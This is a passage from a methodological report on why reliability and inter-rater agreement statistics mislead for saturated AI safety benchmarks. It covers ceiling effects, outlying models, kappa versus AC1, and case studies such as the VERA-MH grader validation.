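The Stanford AIMS Lab recommends omega over alpha for AI benchmarks, because on many of them a handful of items separate the frontier models while most items are saturated. This is good advice for a test with a large pool of items, only some of them saturated, but it helps much less when the whole test is saturated. An item that every model passes has no variance, so its loading can't be estimated. If 20 models each fail 2% of requests independently, about 67 of 100 items will have no failures, and most of the rest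 will have only one. In the six-item simulations described above, omega fell almost as far as alpha once all the items were skewed.

Omega can also overestimate consistency. The simulation study *Monte Carlo simulation with confusion matrix paradigm* included conditions in which a good index should have shown no consistency. With six items and 250 test-takers, omega had a bias of 38%, compared with 12% for alpha. The study suggests that this is because omega can't fall below zero, so errors can only push it upwards. This bias is a serious drawback near a ceiling, where the evaluator most needs to know whether the models differ at all.

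Ordinal alpha is meant to correct the low correlations between items that reduce alpha when scores are near the maximum. It uses the same formula as alpha but replaces the ordinary correlations with polychoric ones, which estimate how strongly two items would correlate if we could observe a continuous tendency behind each response instead of a pass or a failure. Metsämuuronen (2022), in *Deflation-Corrected Estimators of Reliability*, argues for corrections of this kind. He points out that the ordinary correlation between an item and the total score can approach zero for very easy items, even if the underlying relationship is perfect. He calls this loss "deflation" to distinguish it from the effect of random error. In one dataset he cites, alpha was 0.46 and ordinal alpha was 0.85.

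Metsämuuronen's other example closely resembles a saturated safety test. A national assessment gave 7,770 students eight very easy items, worth 11 points in total, to check whether they understood the language of instruction. The testers expected mistakes only from students with a different first language, and 72% of all students got full marks. Alpha was 0.25. When he replaced the item–total correlations with Somers' D, a measure of how well one ordering agrees with another, the coefficient rose to 0.86.

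Chalmers (2018), in *On Misconceptions and the Limited Usefulness of Ordinal Alpha*, objects that ordinal alpha describes a hypothetical test. It estimates what the reliability might be if the items had many more response categories, and he compares this to using the Spearman–Brown formula to predict the reliability of a longer test that nobody has given yet. He concludes that ordinal alpha doesn't belong in routine reports. Its defenders have replied that researchers may choose which quantity to measure, and that the underlying tendency is a legitimate choice.

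Chalmers's argument is stronger for anyone who has to use the scores. In the language assessment, 72% of the students have the same score, and no coefficient can put them in order. The choice of coefficient also affects the standard error of measurement, which is 0.87 standard deviations with the uncorrected reliability of 0.25 and 0.37 with the corrected value of 0.86. Someone who used the corrected value would report errors less than half as large, although no student's score had become more precise. Metsämuuronen's method is better suited to checking whether items measure something in common despite being easy. A high corrected value could justify writing harder items of the same kind.

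Polychoric correlations are also unreliable when there are too few failures. If two items each have exactly one failing model, the estimated correlation is 1 when the same model fails both and −1 when a different model fails each. Software often avoids these extremes by adding a small constant to empty cells, but then the estimate depends largely on that constant.

### Repeated runs

Evaluators who run the same test twice often summarise the result with an intraclass correlation (ICC). The ICC is the variance between models divided by the total variance, which also includes the variation between runs. It falls near the ceiling for the same reason as alpha. Consider two pools of five models, each run twice on the same 100 items:

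| Model | Pool near the ceiling: run 1, run 2 | Mixed pool: run 1, run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99, 98 | 99, 98 |
| B | 98, 98 | 88, 88 |
| C | 98, 99 | 76, 77 |
| D | 97, 98 | 60, 61 |
| E | 98, 97 | 45, 44 |

In each pool, one model gets the same score in both runs and the other four change by one point. Yet the ICC is 0 for the pool near the ceiling and 0.999 for the mixed pool. These values are for ICC(A,1), which counts any difference between two scores as disagreement, including a shift that affects all models equally. Model A has the same scores in both pools, so its result is no less repeatable in the pool near the ceiling. An ICC of 0 here means only that run 1 doesn't help predict which of these five models will do better in run 2.

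*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes a minimum ICC of 0.70 for evaluations of AI agents, where the coefficient compares agents' success rates with simulated users and with real ones. Caban is right that evaluators often report no reliability statistic or the wrong one. However, a fixed ICC threshold would reject the pool near the ceiling and accept the mixed one, although their scores are equally repeatable. If all the models in a pool had almost the same success rate, a simulator that reproduced every rate to within a point could still fall below the threshold.

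The size of the changes is a better summary for the pool near the ceiling, because most readers of a stability check want to know how much a score would move if someone ran the test again. The average change was 0.8 points and the largest was one point. The within-model SD, calculated from the same differences, is about 0.6 points.

Errors that are small in percentage points can still be large compared with the failure rate. Model A had one failure in the first run and two in the second, so its estimated failure rate doubled. Over a hundred million requests, the difference between 1% and 2% is a million failures. An evaluator should report the number of failures in each run, along with the change in the pass rate. It also helps to check whether the same items fail each time, because failures on different items suggest a low but widespread risk.

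### Reliability of pass/fail decisions

Many safety tests are used to decide whether a model meets a standard. For example, a developer may require a pass rate of at least 90% before releasing a model, without needing to know which of two passing models is better. It makes little sense to penalise such a test when every model passes. Educational testers worked on this problem in the 1970s, after Popham and Husek criticised the traditional reliability coefficients.

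In 1972 Livingston proposed a coefficient for this purpose. Ordinary reliability measures how far scores are from the mean, and his version measures how far they are from the cut-off C:

Livingston's coefficient = (ρs² + (M − C)²) ÷ (s² + (M − C)²)

Here ρ is the ordinary reliability. In the earlier example, every model passes 96 items and half pass each of the other four, and the scores have a mean of 98, a variance of 1.44 and a reliability of 0.31. With a cut-off of 90, the squared distance from the mean to the cut-off is 64. The coefficient is then (0.31 × 1.44 + 64) ÷ (1.44 + 64), which is 0.98.

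Almost all of the increase from 0.31 to 0.98 comes from the 64, the squared distance between the mean score and the cut-off. Even if the ordinary reliability were zero, Livingston's coefficient would still be 0.98. If the developer moved the cut-off to 97, the coefficient would drop to 0.59, and at 98 it would be 0.31 again, while the SEM would remain 1.0 points. Soon after Livingston published the coefficient, critics objected that a greater distance from the cut-off raises its value without making any score more accurate. The coefficient does correctly reflect that decisions are easier when scores are far from the cut-off. But it would be a mistake to quote 0.98 as evidence of precise measurement, or to compare it with an alpha from another test.

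Brennan and Kane's dependability index (1977) has the same structure as Livingston's coefficient, which counts only errors that affect how models compare with each other. The index also counts the luck of getting an easy or difficult set of items, which shifts every model's score in the same direction. This luck matters when the standard is fixed, because an unusually easy set could lift a whole pool over the cut-off. In the example, counting it raises the error variance from 1.0 to just under 2.0, assuming that the items are a random sample from a larger supply and the pool is large. The index at a cut-off of 90 is still 0.97, because the distance from the cut-off dominates it too.

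Decision consistency is easier to interpret. It is the share of models that would get the same pass-or-fail verdict on two equivalent versions of the test. The table below gives both measures for the pool of identical models that each fail 2% of requests. Their scores average 98 with an SD of 1.4, and the ordinary reliability is zero.

| Cut-off | Chance that a model passes | Livingston's coefficient | Decision consistency |
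|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | over 99.99% | 0.97 | over 99.99% |
| 95 | 98% | 0.82 | 97% |
| 97 | 86% | 0.34 | 76% |
| 98 | 68% | 0 | 56% |

The first row shows that a test with zero reliability can still be useful. It can't rank these models, but it can show with near certainty that each scores above 90. In the last row, the same test is nearly useless for decisions as well, because two versions would give a model the same verdict only 56% of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

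Decision consistency also rises with distance from the cut-off, so a developer could get a figure close to 100% by choosing a cut-off so low that no model could fail. At least readers would be unlikely to mistake "all the models passed twice" for a claim about fine distinctions between them. The figure is informative only if someone has justified the cut-off independently, preferably before seeing the scores. For a test of requests that could lead to mass casualties, a cut-off of 90% would be hard to defend however consistent the verdicts are, because a model that fails one request in twenty would nearly always pass.

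## How one outlying result can set the coefficient

Adding one low-scoring model to a pool of models with near-perfect scores can raise a test's reliability coefficient from zero to above 0.95, even though the test gets no better at distinguishing the other models. One model can have the same effect on a correlation between two tests, and a single odd item or mistyped rating can also distort a coefficient.

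### Nine similar models and a tenth

Suppose ten models take two safety tests of 100 items each:

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 98 | 97 | 96 | 96 | 60 |
| Test 2 | 97 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 99 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 96 | 60 |

Models A to I average 98 on each test, with an SD of 1.4. Chance alone would produce about this much spread if every model failed 2% of requests, so KR-21 for these nine models is 0.02.

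Model J lowers the mean of Test 1 to 94.2. The squared distances from the mean add up to 16 for the first nine models. A tenth model that lies d points from their average adds 0.9 × d², and here that is 0.9 × 38², or 1,299.6. The new total is 1,315.6, and dividing it by 9 gives a variance of 146.2. Chance would produce a variance of only 94.2 × 5.8 ÷ 100, or 5.5, if all ten models had the same true pass rate. Therefore

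KR-21 = 100/99 × (1 − 5.5 ÷ 146.2) = 0.97

The coefficient of 0.97 is calculated correctly. If the ten models took another 100 requests of the same kind, J would almost certainly come last again, and the two sets of scores would correlate almost perfectly. But J accounts for 99% of the variance, and the order of the other nine would probably change completely. The standard error of measurement is much less misleading, since it rises only from 1.4 to 2.0 points. A reader could still see from it that a one-point gap between A and B means nothing.

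The tenth model doesn't have to be as bad as J:

| Tenth model's score | 95 | 90 | 80 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KR-21 for all ten | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Adding more high-scoring models reduces the effect only slowly. With 99 models like A to I and one that scores 60, KR-21 is still about 0.87.

A single outlying model can create the correlations between items that produce a high coefficient. Suppose model J has a 40% chance of failing any item and the other nine models each have a 2% chance, with each model's failures independent across items. Among those nine, failures on different items are uncorrelated. Across all ten, the average correlation between two items is 0.24, because a model that fails both is very likely to be J. For a test of 100 items, the Spearman–Brown formula converts this correlation into a coefficient of 0.97.

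### One model and the correlation between two tests

Among the first nine models, the Pearson correlation between Test 1 and Test 2 is exactly 0. With J it is 0.99. The products of each model's distances from the two means add up to 0 for the nine, and J adds 0.9 × 38 × 38, or 1,299.6. The sum of squares on each test is 1,315.6, so

r = 1,299.6 ÷ 1,315.6 = 0.99

In effect, the data consist of a tight cluster and one distant point, and a straight line always fits two points.

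If J had scored 100 on Test 2 instead, it would be 38 points below the others on one test and 2 points above them on the other. It would then add 0.9 × (−38) × 2, or −68.4, to the products, and the sum of squares for Test 2 would be 16 + 0.9 × 2², or 19.6. The correlation becomes

r = −68.4 ÷ √(1,315.6 × 19.6) = −0.43

Among nine of the ten models, those that do well on one test do not tend to do badly on the other, although a reader might conclude otherwise from the negative correlation. If J had scored 98 on Test 2, the correlation would be 0, and with 96 it would be +0.43, so the sign depends on J's responses to four requests.

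Spearman's rank correlation reduces J's influence, because last place is one rank below ninth place however large the gap in scores. When J scores 60 on both tests, its rank is five places below the average rank of the others, which adds 0.9 × 5², or 22.5, to the sum of the products of the ranks' deviations from their means. The other nine contribute −1, and the sum of the squared deviations is 79.5, so Spearman's correlation is 21.5 ÷ 79.5, or 0.27. When J scores 100 on Test 2, the correlation is −0.29. Both values are much closer to zero than Pearson's, but J still accounts for nearly all of each.

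### Why an ordinary bootstrap misleads

The bootstrap is a popular way to put a confidence interval around a coefficient. It draws many samples of the same size from the data, with replacement, and recomputes the coefficient for each. *Medical education research*, an editorial on robust statistics, calls the method very encouraging for alpha, especially with asymmetrical data, but that advice doesn't hold when one observation causes the asymmetry.

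Each draw misses J with probability 0.9, so a resample of ten models contains no copy of J with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. In those resamples, KR-21 is scattered around zero and often negative. In the other 65%, it is almost always between 0.97 and 0.98. The mean of this two-peaked distribution is about 0.5, a value that almost no resample produces, and a 95% interval runs from well below zero to 0.98. An interval that wide is a sign that something is wrong, but a reader could still take it to mean that the reliability might be 0.5 or 0.7, when it is near 0 for the pool without J and near 0.97 for the pool with J.

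The two humps remain in larger pools because the chance that a resample misses one particular model rises slightly as the pool grows, to a limit of 37%. Having several independent weak models helps a lot more than enlarging the pool. With three weak models in a pool of 30, only 4% of resamples miss all three.

An evaluator can instead resample the items and keep the ten models fixed. The resampled coefficients then form a single hump near 0.97, because J does badly on almost any selection of items. The narrow interval supports the claim that new items would give these ten models a similar coefficient. It does not measure how much the coefficient would change with different models, which is usually the greater uncertainty.

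### Outliers that raise alpha and outliers that lower it

Liu (2006), in *Documenting the impact of outliers on Cronbach's coefficient alpha estimate of reliability*, simulated data in which a small share of responses were outliers from a second population. Alpha did not change when the two populations had the same mean (symmetric outliers), but it was too high when the means differed (asymmetric outliers). The error grew with the distance between the means and with the share of outliers, and was smaller when the true reliability was high. *The Impact of Outliers on Cronbach's Coefficient Alpha Estimate of Reliability* (2009) describes the inflation in related simulations by Liu and Zumbo as severe, and extends the work from continuous responses to rating scales.

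A saturated safety test combines the two conditions that Liu found most damaging. If the mean is 98%, no model can score far above it, so any distant outlier must lie below it. The true reliability among the other models is also likely to be low, because they hardly differ.

The same problem occurs in real questionnaires. Fong, Ho and Lam (2010), in *Evaluation of internal reliability in the presence of inconsistent responses*, analysed a health survey of more than 33,000 Hong Kong adolescents. On its two-item scale of physical functioning, 72.7% had the maximum score and alpha was 0.67. They estimated that between 1.5% and 11% of respondents had answered at random. These random answers strengthened the relationship between the two items, although they would be expected to weaken it. Random answers to a three-point item average 2, whereas most healthy teenagers choose 3, so random responders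 tended to score low on both items, as unwell teenagers would. Fong and colleagues concluded that the scale's true alpha was at most 0.67 and could be unacceptably low.

Their correction assumes that random responders choose every option equally often, and they estimated the number of such responders from contradictory answers elsewhere in the survey. The size of the correction is therefore uncertain, but its direction is convincing because the mechanism is simple. In a safety evaluation, a model with a broken prompt template could have the same effect as the random responders. If the grader marked its gibberish unsafe half the time, the model would raise the coefficient considerably.

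Outliers can also lower alpha. *Data entry* (2019), a blog post about a questionnaire used in psychological therapy, describes a team who had stopped work on their study because alpha was only 0.65. Two of the more than 23,000 item scores, an 11 and a 403, were impossible because the maximum was 4. Removing the two participants with those scores raised alpha to 0.93.

Unlike Model J's failures, each bad entry affected only one item. With about 700 participants, a score of 403 adds roughly 230 to the variance of its item and about the same amount to the variance of the total scores. The gap between the total variance and the sum of the item variances hardly changes, but it becomes a much smaller share of the total variance, so alpha falls. A model like J fails many items at once, which widens the gap.

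### Outlying items and ratings

A pass/fail entry can only be 0 or 1, so one wrong label has little effect on a test of 100 items. But a single error can badly distort an average of ratings if a script reads "100" from a grader that should have answered from 1 to 5. Checking that every rating is in range takes a minute and would have caught the 403 immediately.

Invalid entries are easier to deal with than valid but strange ones. *Robust Estimation of Polychoric Correlation* (2024) gives an example from a personality survey in which people rated how well "envious" and "not envious" described them. The usual estimator gave a correlation of about −0.62, which is surprisingly weak for opposites. A robust estimator, which gives less weight to combinations of answers that fit the statistical model badly, gave −0.93. Some respondents had said that both terms described them accurately, or that neither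 did, and carelessness is a reasonable explanation. Assuming carelessness by default would be dangerous in safety tests, because a model that refuses a blunt request but complies when the same request appears inside a story also gives contradictory responses, and that contradiction may be what the evaluator needs to know about.

One outlying item can dominate any correlation computed across items. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether two groups of models fail the same requests. In both groups, 99 of the 100 requests have failure rates near 2%, with an SD of 1.4 points, and these rates are unrelated between the groups. The last request has a failure rate of 40% in both. The correlation across all 100 requests is 0.88, but it would be near zero without the last one. That request deserves attention, but saying that both groups fail it unusually often describes the result better than the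 coefficient does.

Selecting items by their correlations causes a related problem. Kopalle and Lehmann's simulations in *Alpha Inflation* show that alpha can rise substantially when researchers keep only the items that correlate highly, especially in small samples and when only a small fraction of the items remains. In the ten-model pool, the highly correlated items are mainly the 40 that J failed. If the other models' failures are evenly distributed, a test made of those 40 items has a KR-21 above 0.99, but it omits about 60% of the other nine models' failures, which are the only evidence of those models' weaknesses.

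In *Revisiting the Usage of Alpha in Scale Evaluation*, Xiao, Hau and Wang propose that researchers may remove an item if doing so raises alpha or lowers it by less than 0.02, especially on short scales. Once a model like J is in the pool, deleting one item from a saturated 100-item test rarely changes alpha by that much, so the rule would permit the removal of almost any item, including the only one that reveals a particular danger.

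### Leave-one-out tables

The simplest way to find an influential model is to remove each model in turn and recompute the coefficient. For the ten models above, with J scoring 60 on both tests, this gives:

| Models included | KR-21, Test 1 | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| Without one of A to I | 0.97 to 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.55 |
| Without J | 0.02 | 0.00 | −0.02 |

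The first two coefficients barely change when any model except J is removed, so a test that drops a few models at random might easily make them look stable. Spearman's correlation is less sensitive to J, but it ranges from 0.08 to 0.55 depending on which of the nearly identical models is removed. Many of the ranks come from gaps of one or two items, so a rank correlation for this pool is mostly noise even though it limits the outlier's influence.

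Leave-one-out analysis can miss outliers that come in pairs, a problem called masking. Removing any one of the seven strongest models on SimpleSafetyTests leaves KR-21 for the other six between 0.82 and 0.85. It drops to −0.14 without the two weakest of the seven, which scored 91% and 90%, because either one alone is enough to keep the coefficient high.

A plot of the scores would show both models at once, so an evaluator should look at one before deciding which groups to leave out. Larger datasets may need a formal method. *Outliers in Questionnaire Data* (Zijlstra, van der Ark and Sijtsma, 2011) compared six statistics for detecting outliers. The Mahalanobis distance and a statistic based on pairs of items were the best at catching outliers without flagging ordinary respondents. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case is from the centre of the data after allowing for correlations.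 Its usual form requires more test-takers than items, so it won't work on a matrix of ten models and 100 items.

### Robust versions of alpha

Christmann and Van Aelst (2006), in *Robust estimation of Cronbach's alpha*, developed a version of alpha that reflects the reliability of the bulk of the data, to prevent a few outliers from making an unreliable score look reliable, as J does. Welz, Mair and Alfons, in *Robust estimation of reliability coefficients with rating-scale data*, extend the idea to rating scales and to omega. They report that even a very low share of uninformative responses can make estimates from the usual methods arbitrarily poor.

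The free R function that Zhang and Yuan document in *alpha* has a "downweight rate", 0.1 by default, that controls how strongly it discounts unusual cases. Users can also drop chosen cases to compare results with and without them.

Robust methods have two drawbacks near the ceiling. Many of them estimate a covariance matrix for the typical cases, which requires more models than items. An evaluator could first combine the items into a few harm areas, but ten models would still be very few. A typical pattern of responses is also hard to define for items that nearly every model passes, because the typical variance is zero.

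Even when a robust method works, it will give J little or no weight and return a value close to the one for the other nine models. Comparing that value with ordinary alpha is a useful check. If ordinary alpha is 0.97 and robust alpha is near zero, the high reliability comes from a small part of the pool. In a pool of ten, however, a leave-one-out table is more transparent because it also shows which model made the difference and by how much.

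### Old models, new models and related versions

A gap between two groups of models can also produce a high coefficient. Suppose that on each of two tests, five older models average 80 and five newer ones average 98. Within each generation, the scores vary no more than chance would predict, and scores on the two tests are unrelated. Across all ten models, KR-21 is 0.91 and the Pearson correlation between the tests is 0.92. Both coefficients are high only because the newer models score higher.

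Spearman's correlation gives much less protection here than it did against J. Every older model ranks below every newer one on both tests, and that alone produces a rank correlation of 0.76. Leaving out one model at a time doesn't remove the effect either, because four others from its generation remain. The evaluator has to compute the coefficient within each generation, where it is zero.

Such correlations are easy to misread because many things about language models have improved together. Scores on a refusal test could correlate at 0.9 with scores on a mathematics test across several generations of models even if, among models of the same age, those better at mathematics are no more likely to refuse.

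Including several versions of one model distorts the coefficient in a different way, by counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose J's developer releases a second version that does as badly as J on both tests. Spearman's correlation rises from 0.27 to about 0.45, and with a third such version it reaches about 0.57. The extra versions provide no new evidence about whether the tests agree for models from other developers. A standard significance test would treat the three versions as independent observations and overstate the strength of the evidence.

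In the HELM Safety leaderboard data that Stewart and colleagues analysed, 32 of the 81 models came from OpenAI or Anthropic, and models from one developer often share training data and methods. The 81 models therefore provide less independent evidence than 81 unrelated models would. Stewart and colleagues limit their conclusions to this pool of models, and they say that dependence between related models is an unsolved problem for their statistical methods.

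The researchers also tested whether the developer matters once models have the same overall tendency to refuse. They sorted models into three bands of estimated ability and compared OpenAI's models with Anthropic's within each band, one HarmBench item at a time. They set the threshold for a suspicious difference by simulating 5,000 response matrices in which the developer had no effect. A handful of items still differed. Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers matched models on their ability with the same type of request, such as direct requests or copyrighted text. This suggests that the overall score had combined different strengths, though real differences between developers in particular areas could also explain it. The groups are small, and the researchers call their minimum of eight models per developer a practical choice that nobody has validated.

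An evaluator with fewer models can still leave out one developer at a time, or keep only one model per developer, and check whether the coefficient stays about the same. A bootstrap should resample whole developers instead of individual versions. With only four or five developers, though, it would have the same problem as before, because many resamples would omit the developer with the outlying result.

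### Whether to delete the outlier

Deleting J makes the coefficient describe the other nine models better, but J may be the most important result of the evaluation. The ten models failed 58 requests on Test 1, and J accounts for 40 of them. Without J, the mean pass rate rises from 94.2% to 98%, and a reader would not learn that one model complied with 40% of the harmful requests.

The right decision depends on why J is different. An evaluator should read its 40 failed replies before doing any more statistics. If the replies are blank because the connection timed out, or if J received the wrong prompt template, the score is an error and the evaluator should rerun the test. If J is a control known to be unsafe, it should stay in the results but out of a coefficient meant to describe released models, ideally under a rule the evaluator wrote down before seeing the scores.

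If J is a released model and the replies are really unsafe, there is no good reason to exclude it from the results. The evaluator can still compute the coefficient with and without J. KR-21 is 0.97 with J and 0.02 without it, so the test separates J from the other models but can't rank the others. The pass rates also show that J is different, since it scored 60%, with a standard error of about 5 points, and the next-lowest model scored 96%.

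## Checking graders when almost every response is safe

Every pass rate depends on a grader's labels. Evaluators usually check those labels by having a second grader label the same responses and measuring how often the two agree. When nearly all the responses are safe, two graders can agree on more than 97% of them and still disagree about most of the unsafe ones.

### Two graders and 1,000 responses

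Suppose two graders label the same 1,000 responses. They agree that 970 are safe and 5 are unsafe. The first grader alone labels another 12 unsafe, and the second alone labels another 13 unsafe. Their raw agreement is 975 out of 1,000, or 97.5%.

Cohen's kappa compares this with the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The first grader calls 1.7% of responses unsafe and the second 1.8%. If each assigned labels at random at those rates, they would agree on 0.983 × 0.982 + 0.017 × 0.018 of the responses, or 96.6%. They actually agree on 97.5%, which is 0.9 percentage points above chance out of a possible 3.4. Kappa is therefore (0.975 − 0.9656) ÷ (1 − 0.9656), or 0.27.

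Krippendorff's alpha (unrelated to Cronbach's) is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from pairing all the labels at random. It works with more than two graders, missing labels and graded scales. In this example it is also 0.27.

If the graders had disagreed on the same number of responses in a set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe labels, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.95. In 1990 Feinstein and Cicchetti described the combination of high agreement and low kappa as a paradox. In 1993 Byrt, Bishop and Carlin showed that kappa depends on the raw agreement, the imbalance between the labels, and the difference in how often the two graders use each label. They recommended reporting the last two alongside kappa. They also defined an adjusted kappa, which is twice the raw agreement minus 1. It equals 0.95 here, but it is only the raw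 agreement on another scale, so it contains no information about the unsafe label.

Gwet proposed AC1 in 2008 as a more stable alternative to kappa. He reasoned that graders guess only on difficult cases, so chance agreement should be low when one label dominates. AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but sets chance agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of responses that the graders call unsafe. With q = 0.0175, chance agreement is 3.4% and AC1 is 0.97.

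Specific agreement looks at one label at a time. For the unsafe label, it is

2 × both unsafe ÷ (2 × both unsafe + disagreements) = 10 ÷ (10 + 25) = 0.29

When one of these graders calls a response unsafe, the other agrees only 29% of the time, compared with 99% when one calls a response safe. The next table shows both measures for four sets of 1,000 responses.

| Labels | Both safe | Both unsafe | Disagree | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on unsafe |
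|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 970 | 5 | 25 | 97.5% | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Balanced labels | 488 | 487 | 25 | 97.5% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| No shared unsafe label | 975 | 0 | 25 | 97.5% | −0.01 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Second grader always says safe | 983 | 0 | 17 | 98.3% | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |

The last two rows are a reason not to be reassured by a high AC1. Graders who never agree on an unsafe response still get 0.97, and replacing one of them with a program that always prints "safe" raises AC1 to 0.98. AC1 is a reasonable summary of how often two graders give the same label, but a safety evaluator usually needs to know whether they can find the same failures, and AC1 is barely affected by that when failures are rare.

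A low kappa can occur even when graders are careful, because kappa depends on both the graders and the responses, just as a reliability coefficient depends on both the test and the model pool. Suppose two graders each catch 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flag 1% of safe ones, with independent errors. Their kappa is 0.80 if half the responses are unsafe, but 0.42 if only 1% are, even though their skill is the same and their raw agreement rises from 90% to 98%. Kappa is also imprecise when failures are few. In the original example, only five responses got two unsafe labels, and a 95% interval for kappa runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.5.

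Evaluators should therefore publish the four counts. Readers can then compute every coefficient above and see immediately that the agreement about unsafe responses is based on five cases.

### The VERA-MH validation

VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. One language model plays the user and another grades the conversation. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) compared the grader with clinicians employed by Spring Health, the company that developed the test. Three of six clinicians independently rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five dimensions as best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm, or not relevant.

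Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians (95% interval 0.71 to 0.82) and 0.81 between the language-model grader (GPT-4o) and the clinicians' majority rating (interval 0.75 to 0.87).

The alpha of 0.77 can be calculated from the published counts. Clinicians disagreed in 229 of 1,350 pairs of ratings, or 16.96%. Of all ratings, 34% were suboptimal, 31% best practice, 24% high potential for harm and 12% not relevant. Two ratings drawn at random from that pool would differ 72.25% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.1696 ÷ 0.7225, or 0.77. Because nearly a quarter of the ratings were in the most harmful category, the validation as a whole was far from a ceiling.

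Some dimensions were close to one. A preprint of the study gives alpha for each dimension, and the published version gives the number of harmful ratings.

| Dimension | Clinician ratings of high potential for harm | Alpha among clinicians | Alpha, grader and majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects potential risk | 4 of 270 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Confirms risk | 145 of 270 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Guides to human care | 134 of 270 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
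| Supportive conversation | 2 of 270 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Follows AI boundaries | 37 of 270 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The clinicians' alphas are lowest for the two dimensions with almost no harmful ratings. Bentley and colleagues attribute the variation between dimensions to uneven label frequencies. This fits the pattern, though the intervals are wide (0.27 to 0.62 for supportive conversation).

The overall alpha of 0.77 is also higher than the alpha for any single dimension. Chatbots often failed to confirm a user's risk but were hardly ever unsupportive, and clinicians' agreement that the first problem was more common than the second raises alpha when all the ratings go into one calculation. A mixed pool of models raises a reliability coefficient in the same way.

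The grader's 0.91 for supportive conversation, the highest result in the table, doesn't show that it can recognise a harmful conversation of this kind. GPT-4o never used the "harmful" label on that dimension, and it matched the clinicians' majority every time both gave a rating other than "not relevant", so the majority can hardly have used the label either. GPT-4o also never used the "harmful" label for risk detection. To find out whether it would notice a chatbot overlooking signs of suicidal thinking, an evaluator has to test it on conversations where that happens.

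The clinicians' majority vote produced 106 harmful ratings across all five dimensions. The four language models tested as graders caught between 82 (77%) and 90 (85%) of them. When the same model graded the conversations five times, alpha between its runs was 0.92 to 0.98. The graders therefore repeated their own labels much more consistently than they matched the clinicians' labels.

In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) have since applied the test to newer chatbots, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and cite the validation as a reason to trust the automatic grades. In that validation, GPT-4o's alpha with the clinicians' majority ranged from 0.71 to 0.92, depending on the chatbot in the conversations. If newer chatbots make fewer or subtler mistakes, these figures may no longer apply, and evaluators should repeat the comparison on conversations from the new models.

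### Did a ceiling lower clinicians' agreement?

Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) report in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* that agreement fell as scores rose. They studied Hyperscribe, a program that turns recordings of medical visits into chart notes. Its vendor, Canvas Medical, funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

For each of 823 cases, two clinicians wrote separate scoring rubrics. A language model then applied both rubrics to ten notes from each of seven versions of the program. Kendall's tau measured how similarly the two rubrics ranked the ten notes. It is the share of pairs of notes that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The researchers also had a language model write a rubric for each case and compared the rankings from that rubric with those from the clinicians' rubrics.

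| | Versions 1–4 | Versions 5–7 |
|---|---|---|
| Median score | 83–84% | 94–95% |
| Upper quartile | 89–90% | 100% |
| Standard deviation | 31–34 points | 28–29 points |
| Tau, two clinicians' rubrics | 0.47–0.57 | 0.38–0.43 |
| Tau, clinician's and language model's rubrics | 0.34–0.44 | 0.42–0.46 |

Shah and colleagues attribute the drop in the clinicians' tau to "ceiling compression", meaning that notes become harder to rank when most of them score near the maximum. They add that the clinicians did not become less consistent, which must be true because the clinicians never ranked the later notes themselves. Only the notes changed, while the clinicians' rubrics stayed the same.

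The explanation is plausible. An upper quartile of 100% means at least a quarter of the scores were at the maximum, so many notes must have tied. If both rubrics give 100% to the same five of ten notes, 10 of the 45 pairs are ties, and the simplest version of tau can't exceed 0.78 however well the clinicians agree. The researchers also report that the margins separating notes shrank from 17–24 points to 8–9.

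Other parts of the data fit less well. The standard deviation fell by only about 14%, although this figure includes differences between cases, whereas tau depends on differences between notes for the same case. More seriously, agreement between the clinicians' rubrics and the language model's rubrics did not fall, even though it was calculated from the same compressed scores. Shah and colleagues conclude that the language model's rubrics must have improved at the same time. But they describe generating 823 of these rubrics, one per case, which suggests that they used the same rubrics to score all seven versions. If so, the rubrics could not have improved, and something about the notes other than their scores must have changed.

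New foundation models are an obvious candidate, because the program switched to them between versions 4 and 5, when the scores jumped. Clinicians had also kept only rubrics that reliably separated the best from the worst of three to five notes they had seen. If most of those notes came from older models, the rubrics would target the older models' mistakes and might separate the newer notes less consistently. The language model's rubrics were not selected this way. Tau also varied from 0.47 to 0.57 among the first four versions, whose median scores were nearly identical, so it can change for reasons other than a ceiling.

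Compression probably explains part of the fall, but we can't tell how much from these seven versions. A better test would use only the older notes and compare cases where the ten scores are close together with cases where they are far apart. If tau in the closely scored cases is as low as it later was for the newer models, compression alone could account for the drop. Shah and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting the spread of the scores alongside agreement.

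### Disagreement about what counts as safe

Low agreement can also mean that graders hold different standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to mental health prompts on eight five-point scales. Even after a 90-minute session to align how they used the scales, their intraclass correlations were low, from 0.09 to 0.30.

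The psychiatrists agreed least on whether a response set proper boundaries and was clear about the limits of an AI system. Krippendorff's alpha on this scale was −0.20, so two psychiatrists' ratings of the same response differed more, on average, than two ratings picked at random. One psychiatrist (Rater C) gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, while another (Rater A) spread ratings across 3, 4 and 5.

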